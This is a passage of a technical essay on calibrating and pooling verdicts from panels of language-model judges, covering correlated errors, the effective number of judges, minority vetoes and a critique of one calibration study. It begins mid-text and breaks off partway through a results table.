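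Take a panel with 200 known answers. It gave 100 of them a probability of 0.9, and 80 were correct. It gave the other 100 a probability of 0.2, and 30 were correct. The fitted line has to take log-odds of 2.20 to 1.39 and log-odds of −1.39 to −0.85, so

a = (1.39 + 0.85)/(2.20 + 1.39) = 0.62

and b is 0.02. The panel is overconfident, and the evaluator should read a pooled 0.95 as 0.86. The standard error of a is about 0.09, which is small enough to be confident that tempering helps. With only 20 answers in the same proportions it would be 0.29, and the data would be compatible with no adjustment at all.

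Small samples can mislead because some factor always fits best in hindsight. A perfectly calibrated pool that gives 80% on each of 20 questions should get about 16 right. But 21% of the time it will get 18 or more right, making the best-fitting factor at least 1.58, and 20% of the time it will get 14 or fewer, making the factor 0.61 or less. So about two evaluators in five would substantially adjust a pool that was already calibrated.

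Published factors vary a lot too. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review, gives a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the factor with the best Brier score in a 2014 study of 69 geopolitical events by Satopää and colleagues. The lower figure turns a pooled 80% into 83%, and the upper one into 99.6%. Satopää and colleagues argue that a formula with a single parameter resists overfitting. It is less able to overfit than a flexible curve, but a factor fitted to one crowd's questions can still be badly wrong for another crowd.

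The basic safeguard is to test the factor on questions not used to fit it. This is easy to get wrong when the same question appears more than once. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits Platt scaling to all forecasts but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every forecast. Forecasts of the same question on other dates stay in the fitting data, so the paper warns that its results may be too optimistic. Leaving out all forecasts of a question together avoids this problem.

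The same paper adjusts b separately for each of nine question sources but uses one value of a for all of them. Adjusting b corrects a source's forecasts when they are generally too high or too low, but a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own a.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles small groups by mixing each group's a and b with the overall values. A group with n known outcomes gets a weight of n/(n+50) on its own fit, so at 50 outcomes its own values and the overall values count equally. The paper also fits each correction only to outcomes known at the time of the forecast. On 4,974 questions, Platt scaling of forecasts made without a language model scored 0.0757, and a more flexible method that allows any rising curve did almost no better, at 0.0756.

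### Correcting the judges or the pool

The evaluator can correct each judge before pooling, or pool first and correct the result. One comparison used forecasts from 1,401 volunteers on 176 resolved questions about world events. It fitted two-parameter curves like Platt scaling to 90% of the questions and scored them on the rest, doing this ten times.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | about 0.153 |
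| Average the probabilities, then correct the average | 0.120 |
| Correct everyone with one curve, then average the probabilities | 0.123 |
| Correct everyone with one curve, then average the log-odds | 0.112 |
| Correct each person with their own curve, then average the probabilities | 0.141 |
| Correct each person with their own curve, then average the log-odds | 0.110 |

When all judges have the same a and b, averaging their corrected log-odds gives exactly the same result as correcting the log-odds pool. The advantage of 0.112 over 0.120 therefore comes from averaging log-odds, not from correcting first.

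The order of adjusting and pooling matters when each judge has a separate curve. Separate curves should help, since one judge may be far more overconfident than another, but going from one curve to 1,401 only improved the score from 0.112 to 0.110, probably because many people had answered too few questions to reveal much about their habits. Individual curves did poorly with averaged probabilities, which makes sense because the mean of calibrated judges is underconfident and nothing corrects it afterwards.

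Model judges are better suited to individual correction, because an evaluator can have each of them mark thousands of answers. Lichtendahl and colleagues' method also allows an uncalibrated judge's probability to be replaced with a corrected one before combining. A sensible procedure for a panel with long records is to correct each judge, take the log-odds pool, and then fit one more a and b to the pool. The last step is necessary because individual correction does not account for the overlap in the judges' evidence. This fit should use answers that the individual corrections did not use, or the judges will look better than they are.

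Correcting each judge well doesn't make pooling unnecessary. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of weaker language models as forecasters, applied Platt scaling to each model separately. The best pooled pair of models still outperformed the best corrected model in 14 of 16 comparisons.

### When the majority is wrong

Extremizing helps only if the pool is on the right side of the reference point. If a crowd gives a 60% chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a factor of 2 raises this to 69% and increases the error. A fitted factor doesn't solve the problem, because it reflects the average question and this one is unusual.

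In *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2024) propose a way to adjust the pooled probability without past data. They ask each judge to give a probability and to predict the average probability the others will give. In their model, everyone starts from the same prior belief, which may be misleading, and then receives some private evidence. For example, people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia also know that many others will think of Sydney first.

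Judges with stronger evidence for "yes" expect the others to lean towards "yes" too, but less strongly. So if P is a judge's own answer and M is the judge's prediction of the others' average, M rises with P along a straight line with a slope below 1. A judge with no private evidence answers with the shared prior and expects the others' average to match it, so the prior is the point where M equals P.

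In the Sydney case, suppose that people who say 100% expect the others to average 80%, and people who say 10% expect 62%. The line through these points is M = 0.6 + 0.2P, where P is a person's own probability and M is the average they expect from the others. M equals P at 0.75, so the crowd began at 75%. Its private evidence lowered the average to 60%, so that evidence favours "no". Extremizing away from 75% with a factor of 2 gives 43%, which correctly favours "no".

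Peker and Wilkening tested the method on questions about general knowledge, sports and the prices of artworks. With factors in the range Baron and colleagues had found, it generally improved calibration compared with several other methods that use judges' predictions of one another. One of these, minimal pivoting, moves the judges' average answer away from their average prediction of others' answers. In the Sydney case, the average answer is 60% and the average prediction is 72%, so pivoting also lowers the estimate. Peker and Wilkening found that minimal pivoting's corrections were too small. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a larger correction and proves that it is the largest of its type that still guarantees an improvement over the simple average.

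These methods require judges to understand what evidence the others are likely to have, and some judges must have private evidence that points to the right answer. If all the judges learned the same wrong answer from the same textbook, they will expect each other to give it, and their predictions will not reveal the mistake. A panel of closely related language models could easily have this problem.

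## Shared errors and the effective number of judges

When judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each pair of models scored between 0.76 and 0.78, but each model's agreement with the human reference was only 0.52 to 0.60.

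### From error records to an effective number

To find out how many mistakes judges share, an evaluator needs questions with known answers. For each judge, the evaluator records a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then compares the records pair by pair. Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If they made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 9 questions. If both are in fact wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors is

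(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)) = (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and p₁₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong. The correlation is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

The evaluator then averages the correlations over all pairs of judges. With k judges and a mean correlation of c, the effective number of judges is

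k/(1 + (k−1)c)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. For forecasts of a quantity, the squared error of the panel's average is v(1 + (k−1)c)/k, as shown earlier. The squared error for n independent judges is v/n, and setting the two equal gives an effective number of n = k/(1 + (k−1)c).

| Mean correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited judges |
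|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of judges approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation between the judges' errors, so even a modest correlation makes a large panel little better than a small one. The formula for the effective number comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

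### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language-model judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with low, medium and high disagreement among people.

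| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Effective number for ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

Comparing the panel with its best judge is slightly unfair, since nobody knows which judge is best until someone has marked the answers. On MNLI the average judge was 67.5% accurate, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. But the vote was inefficient, since removing any one of six judges would have raised its accuracy. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised it only to 72.2%.

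In the last row, people look about twice as independent as the models, but the comparison favours people. Kohli simulated the human judges by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 collected. With nine labels, the effective numbers would be about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9. More importantly, the right answer is whatever the majority of people chose, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted.

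Adding more models didn't help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and found effective numbers of 1.97 to 2.23. The figure depends on the target. When the aim was to reproduce the full spread of human labels instead of the most common one, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions

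Judges with nothing in common can still be wrong on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Engineers encountered this problem when they combined separately written versions of a program by vote. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's central idea that the chance of failure varies from input to input. If two judges each have error rate θ on a given question and err independently on it, the probability that both are wrong, averaged over questions, is E[θ²]. This equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ, so any variation in difficulty makes their errors correlated across questions.

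Kohli tried to allow for difficulty by sorting the items into three equal bins according to how much people disagreed about them. For each bin and correct label, the study counted how often each judge gave each answer, then simulated judges who voted independently at those rates. Averaged over the kinds of vote split that the real panel produced, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. The gap was 14 points on SNLI and 8 on AlphaNLI. Allowing for difficulty explained only 7% of the MNLI gap with three bins and 14% with ten.

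But these bins measure difficulty for people, which may be quite different from difficulty for models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of news summaries by people and by 17 models. It measured how far ratings strayed from what the summary's overall quality and the raters' strictness would predict. The correlation between this measure for people and for models was only 0.145.

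A bin can therefore mix items that are easy for models with items that are hard for them. Suppose nine judges err independently on every item in a bin, with an error rate of 10% on half of the items and 60% on the other half. With two possible answers, the majority vote is right on 63% of the items. An evaluator who knew only the average error rate of 35% would predict 83%. This 20-point gap is nearly as large as the 22-point gap on MNLI, but here the gap comes entirely from differences in difficulty within the bin.

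Better bins can explain much more of the shared error. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether four models could tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated copies. For 38.8% of the fakes, all four models were wrong. Independent models with the same average success rate would all have been wrong on 9.9%. But the fakes came from six image generators, and the models caught 98% of one generator's images and 6% of another's. Multiplying the models' miss rates separately for each generator gives a shared miss rate of about 29%, so differences between generators account for roughly two thirds of the excess over 9.9%.

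Nobody has found equally good bins for the language tasks, so we can't tell from the 22-point gap how much of the correlation comes from common misconceptions. The pattern of errors on MNLI suggests that some of it does. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and in about half of those cases the mistake was to label the item a contradiction, which is the correct label for only 16.5% of items. But 36 of the 51 were among the third of items that divided people most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, since the effective number of judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

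An evaluator deciding how far to trust a vote needs to know how strongly the judges' errors are correlated more than why they are correlated. The cause is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the judges make the same errors because some items are hard, for example, an evaluator who can recognise those items can send them to people.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

Suppose nine judges are each 68% accurate, right and wrong answers are equally common beforehand, and all nine agree. If their errors are independent, each vote adds 0.75 to the log-odds, for a total of 6.78, which gives a probability of 99.9%. A simple correction for shared errors multiplies this total by 2.18/9, as if only 2.18 independent judges had voted. This reduces the log-odds to 1.64, which gives a probability of 84%.

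Each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, so an 8–1 vote counts as seven votes before scaling. The table compares this rule with Kohli's MNLI results and with the simulation of independent judges.

| Vote | Items | Majority actually right | Simulated independent judges | Scaled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% | 78% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% | 71% |
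| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% | 63% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% | 55% |

The scaled figures are within 9 points of the truth in every row, while figures that assume independence are off by up to 36 points. Even so, the scaled figure of 84% for a unanimous vote is clearly too low, since the observed figure is 90.9% with a standard error of 1.6 points.

One reason is that the task has three possible answers. The calculation treats all wrong answers as the same, but judges who are wrong can choose different ones. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, they agreed on a single wrong answer only 29 times. If a judge is wrong 32% of the time and its errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, the odds of the right label against either one are 0.68/0.16, or 4.25. Raising this to the power 2.18 gives 23.4, and the probability of the right label is 23.4/(23.4 + 2), or 92%. That is very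 close to the record, but partly by luck, since the models' errors don't split evenly.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. For example, two panels might each have three judges who are wrong half the time. In the first panel, the number of wrong judges is always odd, and the four possible patterns are equally common, so all three are wrong on 25% of questions. In the second, the number is always even, again with four equally common patterns, so all three are never wrong together. The correlation between any two judges is zero in both panels, so the effective number of judges is three in both.

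Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but a higher rate of shared failure than predicted is worrying for anyone who relies on unanimity.

An evaluator who has hundreds of unanimous votes with known outcomes should use the fraction that were correct. The scaling is for evaluators who have few such votes but know roughly how accurate and how correlated the judges are.

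### The same wrong answers

An error record shows which questions a judge gets wrong but not which wrong answer it gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
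| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Chance here means choosing at random among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated judges would probably agree somewhat more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues also found that models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for these factors. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

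Shared errors distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge model's answers, the judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

### Judges that accept too much

Judges on a panel can also share a tendency to accept whatever they check. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on AI-written feedback for 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been about 92.5% accurate.

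For such judges, a rejection carries far more information than an acceptance. If a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is valid by 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, and a rejection divides them by 0.25/0.04, or 6.25. If 14 independent judges like this vote on an output that starts with a 92.5% chance of being valid, two rejections leave the chance at 86%. Three rejections lower it to 43%, even though the other 11 judges accepted the output.

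This is a reason to use a minority veto, which marks an output as invalid if enough judges reject it, even when most accept it. Jain and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of four rejections out of 14. They used the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human marking for six models. After they repaired most of the missing verdicts, the largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority vote. Before the repair, the largest error with a majority vote was 14.8 points, while the missing verdicts barely affected the veto.

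The veto caught 31% of invalid feedback, compared with 19% for the majority vote, so it still missed more than two thirds. Its threshold came from the same human-marked cases that produced these scores, so the veto's score is probably slightly too high.

The right threshold varies from one panel to another. A judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so a single rejection from that judge is nearly conclusive. Other judges are too strict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), language models gave lower scores than people on average in six of seven sets of graded work. Letting any one judge veto an output would make a panel like that worse. An evaluator therefore needs marked examples of both valid and invalid outputs before choosing a threshold.

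### What lowers the correlation

Changing the prompt made little difference in Kohli's tests. The effective number on MNLI was 2.17 after a change of wording, 2.15 after reversing the order of the labels and 2.17 at a higher temperature, which makes replies more random. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Each test made the same change for the whole panel, so the results rule out one unlucky prompt as the cause of the low effective number, but they don't show whether giving each judge its own prompt would raise it.

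Li and colleagues came closer to testing that by reordering the answer options for one judge at a time. The reordering changed some of the judge's answers, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new answers remained more closely tied to the rest of the panel's than they would have been after random changes of the same kind.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not replace asking a second judge. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which a model answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

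Choosing models from different companies helps a little. In Kohli's panel, the mean correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, but the three most correlated pairs were all models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, less than the 2.09 that seven judges would have at the panel's original correlation.

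A different kind of model may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return probabilities over fixed answers without writing text. Where one of them, Jev, made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts were wrong in the same way, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. The Decider is itself a retrained language model, which may explain part of the overlap.

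People seem to differ from models more than models differ from one another. In Tan and colleagues' study of photographs, the four models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with any one model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. There were only about two human answers per image, and random error in those answers would somewhat lower the correlations between people and models. People also used knowledge that the models didn't apply. All four models accepted a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes as real, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together.

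Giving judges different evidence should help for the same reason. A judge that runs a program's tests won't be misled by a persuasive but wrong explanation of the code, while several judges who only read the explanation might be. Having one judge check the sources and another the arithmetic could have a similar effect. These suggestions are inferred from how the correlation arises, so an evaluator should still measure whether they work.

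Low correlation isn't worth having at any price, since a judge who flips a coin has errors that are unrelated to everyone else's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show the trade-off by rearranging the correlation formula. Two judges both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of false claims that each accepts. If both shares are 30% and the correlation is 0.36, the judges accept the same false claim 16.6% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Keeping it at 0.36 but lowering both shares to 25% reduces it to 13.0%.

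Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal states of 15 models. The two correlations are the averages they found within and across model families. Pairing models across families lowered the rate of shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Sometimes an evaluator can improve both accuracy and diversity. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and the accuracy of the vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements on the same items they scored, so some of the gain may be luck, but it makes sense that a weaker judge can add more than another near copy of a strong one. (Weak judges can also become more useful once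 the evaluator recalibrates the panel.)

Without known answers, an evaluator can't measure these correlations but can still catch some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give judges pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If two judges each accept both claims, they have shared an error, since one claim is false. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. The true rate can be much higher, because judges who accept only the false claim are as consistent as judges who accept only the true one, and the evaluator can't tell them apart.

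## Calibrating a panel of model judges with known answers

An evaluator with a few hundred correctly marked answers can measure how accurate each judge is and how far the panel's combined confidence overshoots. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the marked answers into three parts, keeping all versions of a question together.
2. On the first part, count how often each judge is right. A judge with accuracy a gets the weight ln(a/(1−a)), the log-odds of a.
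3. For each new answer, add the weights of the judges who vote "yes, it is correct" and subtract the weights of those who vote "no". Unless half of all answers are correct, add the log-odds of the base rate too.
4. On the second part, fit a curve that maps these sums to the share of answers that were correct.
5. On the third part, score the resulting probabilities against simple alternatives, such as the base rate and the best single judge.

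The judges' weights and the calibration curve need to be fitted on separate sets of known answers. If both use the same set, the judges will look more accurate than they are, and the curve will correct their overconfidence too little.

Suppose three judges vote on an answer, and half of all answers are correct.

| Accuracy | Weight | Vote | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.197 | yes | +2.197 |
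| 0.7 | 0.847 | yes | +0.847 |
| 0.3 | −0.847 | no | +0.847 |

The third judge is wrong so often that its "no" is evidence for "yes", as strong as a "yes" from a judge that is right 70% of the time. The sum is 3.89, which means odds of 49 to 1, or a 98% chance that the answer is correct if the judges err independently. Before reversing a judge's votes, the evaluator should check that the program reading them hasn't swapped the two options.

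If the judges share errors, 98% is too high. Suppose step 4 fits a Platt scaling curve with a slope of 0.5 and no intercept. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, so 49 to 1 becomes 7 to 1, and the probability falls to 87.5%.

Short records need some caution, because a judge who got ten out of ten right would have an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* avoids this by giving a judge with c right out of n a weight of ln((c+1)/(n−c+1)). A judge who is right on 9 of 10 gets 1.61, and one right on 90 of 100 gets 2.11.

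A single accuracy per judge is also not enough for judges that accept nearly everything. For the judge described earlier, which accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, a "yes" should add only 0.25 and a "no" should subtract 1.83. With enough invalid examples, the evaluator can estimate the two acceptance rates separately.

A panel of such judges may be overconfident only when it says "yes". Platt scaling can't fix this well, because it stretches or shrinks high and low probabilities by the same factor. Beta calibration gives each end its own slope:

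logit(q) = a ln(p) − b ln(1−p) + c

Here p is the panel's probability and q the corrected one. Platt scaling is the case where a equals b. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a probability of 0.98 falls to 0.87, while 0.02 stays at 0.02. This correction has three parameters to estimate instead of Platt scaling's two, so *Calibrate, Don't Curate* adds a penalty that pulls the curve towards q = p.

### Estimating accuracy without marks

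Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for estimating judges' accuracy when nobody has marked the answers. It starts with a guess about each item, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets them out:

- Treat the current probabilities for each item as if they were marks, and use them to estimate how often each judge gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".
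- Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.

The method repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. It gives less weight to judges that often disagree with the others and corrects for any judge's consistent bias.

The method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models violate this assumption because they share training data. Suppose two judges are copies with 70% accuracy and a third, independent judge is 90% accurate. The copies always agree, so they always decide the majority vote. The method therefore rates them 100% accurate and the third judge 66% accurate, which is how often it agrees with them. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, so collecting more votes doesn't help.

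Known answers help if the method keeps using them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for two model judges. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labels what people can see and hear in videos, held the known answers fixed throughout. Fixing them seems safer, because starting values alone can't stop later rounds from drifting towards whatever the judges agree on.

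### Are a hundred judges better than five?

*Calibrate, Don't Curate*, published in May 2026, asks whether an evaluator should keep only the most accurate judges or keep all of them and calibrate the result. It uses four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two responses. In each of 100 random splits, half of the pairs served for fitting and half for testing. These are the log losses with accuracy-weighted voting:

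| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 38 | 104 | 174 | 53 |
| Pairs | 350 | 2,985 | 1,865 | 419 |
| All judges, no calibration | 1.218 | 0.411 | 1.454 | 0.777 |
| Top five, no calibration | 0.583 | 0.214 | 0.679 | – |
| All judges, beta calibration | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Top five, beta calibration | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.014 |

Without calibration, the full panels had higher log loss than the top five, and on three benchmarks they did worse than answering 50% every time, which gives a loss of 0.693. The full panels were far too confident because they added up dozens of weights as if the judges were independent. On JudgeBench, the full panel gave at least 90% confidence on 87% of the pairs and was right on only 78% of those. After beta calibration, the full panels had lower loss than the top five on every benchmark.

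But the calibrated losses are suspiciously low. A log loss of 0.006 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.4%. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs, and applying beta calibration to the share of votes raised this to 100%. A curve that takes only the vote share as input cannot identify which majorities are wrong, so the answers must have come from something other than the votes.

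This could be due to how the data code the correct answer. If the data record a vote as 1 when it picks the better response and 0 otherwise, the correct answer is 1 for every pair. A calibrator can then be right every time by learning to output 1 regardless of the votes.

Several of the paper's results fit this explanation:

- The most flexible methods reached a log loss of 0.001 on pairs they hadn't seen. That is the lowest possible score, because the paper caps probabilities at 0.999. The paper blames memorisation of the fitting data, but memorised answers don't help with new pairs unless the answer is always the same.
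- In a test of label budgets, Platt scaling left the JudgeBench loss at 1.230 with anything from 20 to 150 labels. Even a poor fit should have reached about 0.69 by setting both parameters to zero. A program that finds only one kind of answer in the data may refuse to fit the curve at all.
- The paper says that it scored added judges' verdicts as correct when they matched the right side, which is the coding described above.

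The paper's safeguard, a test with random labels, gave losses of 0.70 to 0.75, as it should. The test couldn't have caught this problem, because the labels are no longer all the same once they are randomized.

This explanation is inferred from published numbers and could be checked against the study's code. Anyone building a panel can rule the problem out by swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs and changing the votes and correct answers to match. A method that doesn't rely on the order of the responses will score about the same as before. The evaluator should also report the score for always stating the base rate, which would have been close to zero here if the explanation is right.

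Temperature scaling better shows what calibration achieved. It multiplies the log-odds by a single factor and has no intercept, so it treats the two responses alike and can't exploit the coding. It lowered the full panel's loss to 0.545 on JudgeBench and 0.229 on RewardBench. The three most accurate judges had losses of about 0.50 and 0.20 without calibration, so on these numbers, keeping every judge had no advantage.

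The suggested minimum of 30 labels is doubtful too. With 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling had the same loss to three decimal places on all four benchmarks. With 30, the JudgeBench loss for beta calibration fell from 0.567 to 0.018, probably because the software switched methods at 30 labels.

### What a limited number of labels can support

Accuracy-weighted voting ignores interactions between judges, such as when two judges' agreement is informative only if a third disagrees. A table of how often the answer was correct for each pattern of votes could capture every interaction. But seven judges who vote yes or no can produce 128 patterns, or 2,187 if they can also declare a tie, so most patterns will be rare or missing in a small sample.

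Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, published in June, compared such tables with simpler methods, including averages, accuracy-weighted votes and regressions on the votes. They used a pool of seven judges and let each method choose how many of them to use. The table gives the mean squared error on test cases:

| | Labels for fitting | Simple methods | Pattern table |
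|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0238 | 0.0259 |
| | 800 | 0.0225 | 0.0251 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2285 | 0.2257 |
| | 300 | 0.1857 | 0.2031 |
| SummEval (ratings of summaries) | 32 | 0.0511 | 0.0559 |
| | 800 | 0.0435 | 0.0454 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 50 | 0.2383 | 0.2395 |
| | 400 | 0.2324 | 0.2331 |

Simple methods did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The tables didn't catch up when given more labels, which suggests that these judges' votes contain few interactions worth learning. No method worked well on Arena100K compared with always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

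These results also cast doubt on the May study. Squared error can't exceed log loss, so its calibrated LLMBar panel must have had a squared error of 0.012 or less. The lowest squared error Zhu and colleagues got was 0.186. Their panel was smaller, but it is hard to believe that 46 more judges with overlapping errors would remove over 90% of the error.

The pattern table does better when interactions between judges matter. Zhu and colleagues constructed data in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of six judges vote yes, a signal that adding up weights misses. With 16 labels, 77% of test cases had a pattern that hadn't appeared in the labeled data, and the table's error was 0.224. By 512 labels every pattern had appeared, and the error eventually fell to 0.061. Real judges are unlikely to follow such a rule, but the example shows that an evaluator would need a clear gain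 on separate data and few unseen patterns before trusting a table.

The label counts in the table understate how many labels were needed. On RewardBench, the researchers used 300 more to rank the judges and another 300 to choose among the fitted methods. As a default, they suggest using a quarter of the labels to rank judges, half to fit the methods and a quarter to choose among them. An evaluator who decides beforehand to use all the judges and one simple method can keep nearly all the labels for fitting and testing.

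### Correcting what the judges have in common

Recalibration can lower a panel's confidence when its judges share a bias, but it can't identify which answers the bias helped. If length raises the judges' scores, for example, a long bad answer and a short good one may get the same score and therefore the same corrected probability.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) describes a method that is meant to remove such biases before pooling. It rewrites answers in ways that shouldn't affect quality, such as changing the formatting or length or swapping the order of two candidates, and has the same judges score both versions. It then shrinks the parts of the scores that changed most under rewriting, and gives more weight to judges whose scores distinguish between answers but barely change with the rewrites.

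Shin and Sala prove that if scores depend on quality and on some irrelevant feature in the same way, no number of scores is enough to tell the two apart. The rewrites add information that the original scores lack, because each rewrite changes one of the two and leaves the other alone.

They tested the method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small models. It beat plain averaging on all of them, though by very different amounts:

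| | Measure | Plain average | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | mean absolute error | 1.089 | 0.508 |
| HelpSteer2 | mean absolute error | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| Chatbot Arena | accuracy | 55.1% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | accuracy | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| MT-Bench | accuracy | 61.3% | 62.4% |

The method doesn't require marks for the rewritten pairs, but it uses marked answers to choose the kinds of rewrite and tune its settings. The rewrites are its weak point, because if clearer formatting makes an answer more useful, the method will remove part of what the evaluator wanted to measure. Shin and Sala report accuracy and error but not calibration, so an evaluator who wants probabilities still has to fit a curve to the pooled scores.

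Tian and colleagues take a different approach to combining judges. They give the panel's verdicts, confidence scores and written explanations to another language model, the fuser, which decides on a final verdict and confidence. The explanations could help, because a lone dissenter may have found a real mistake. Their test used the 350 pairs of JudgeBench:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
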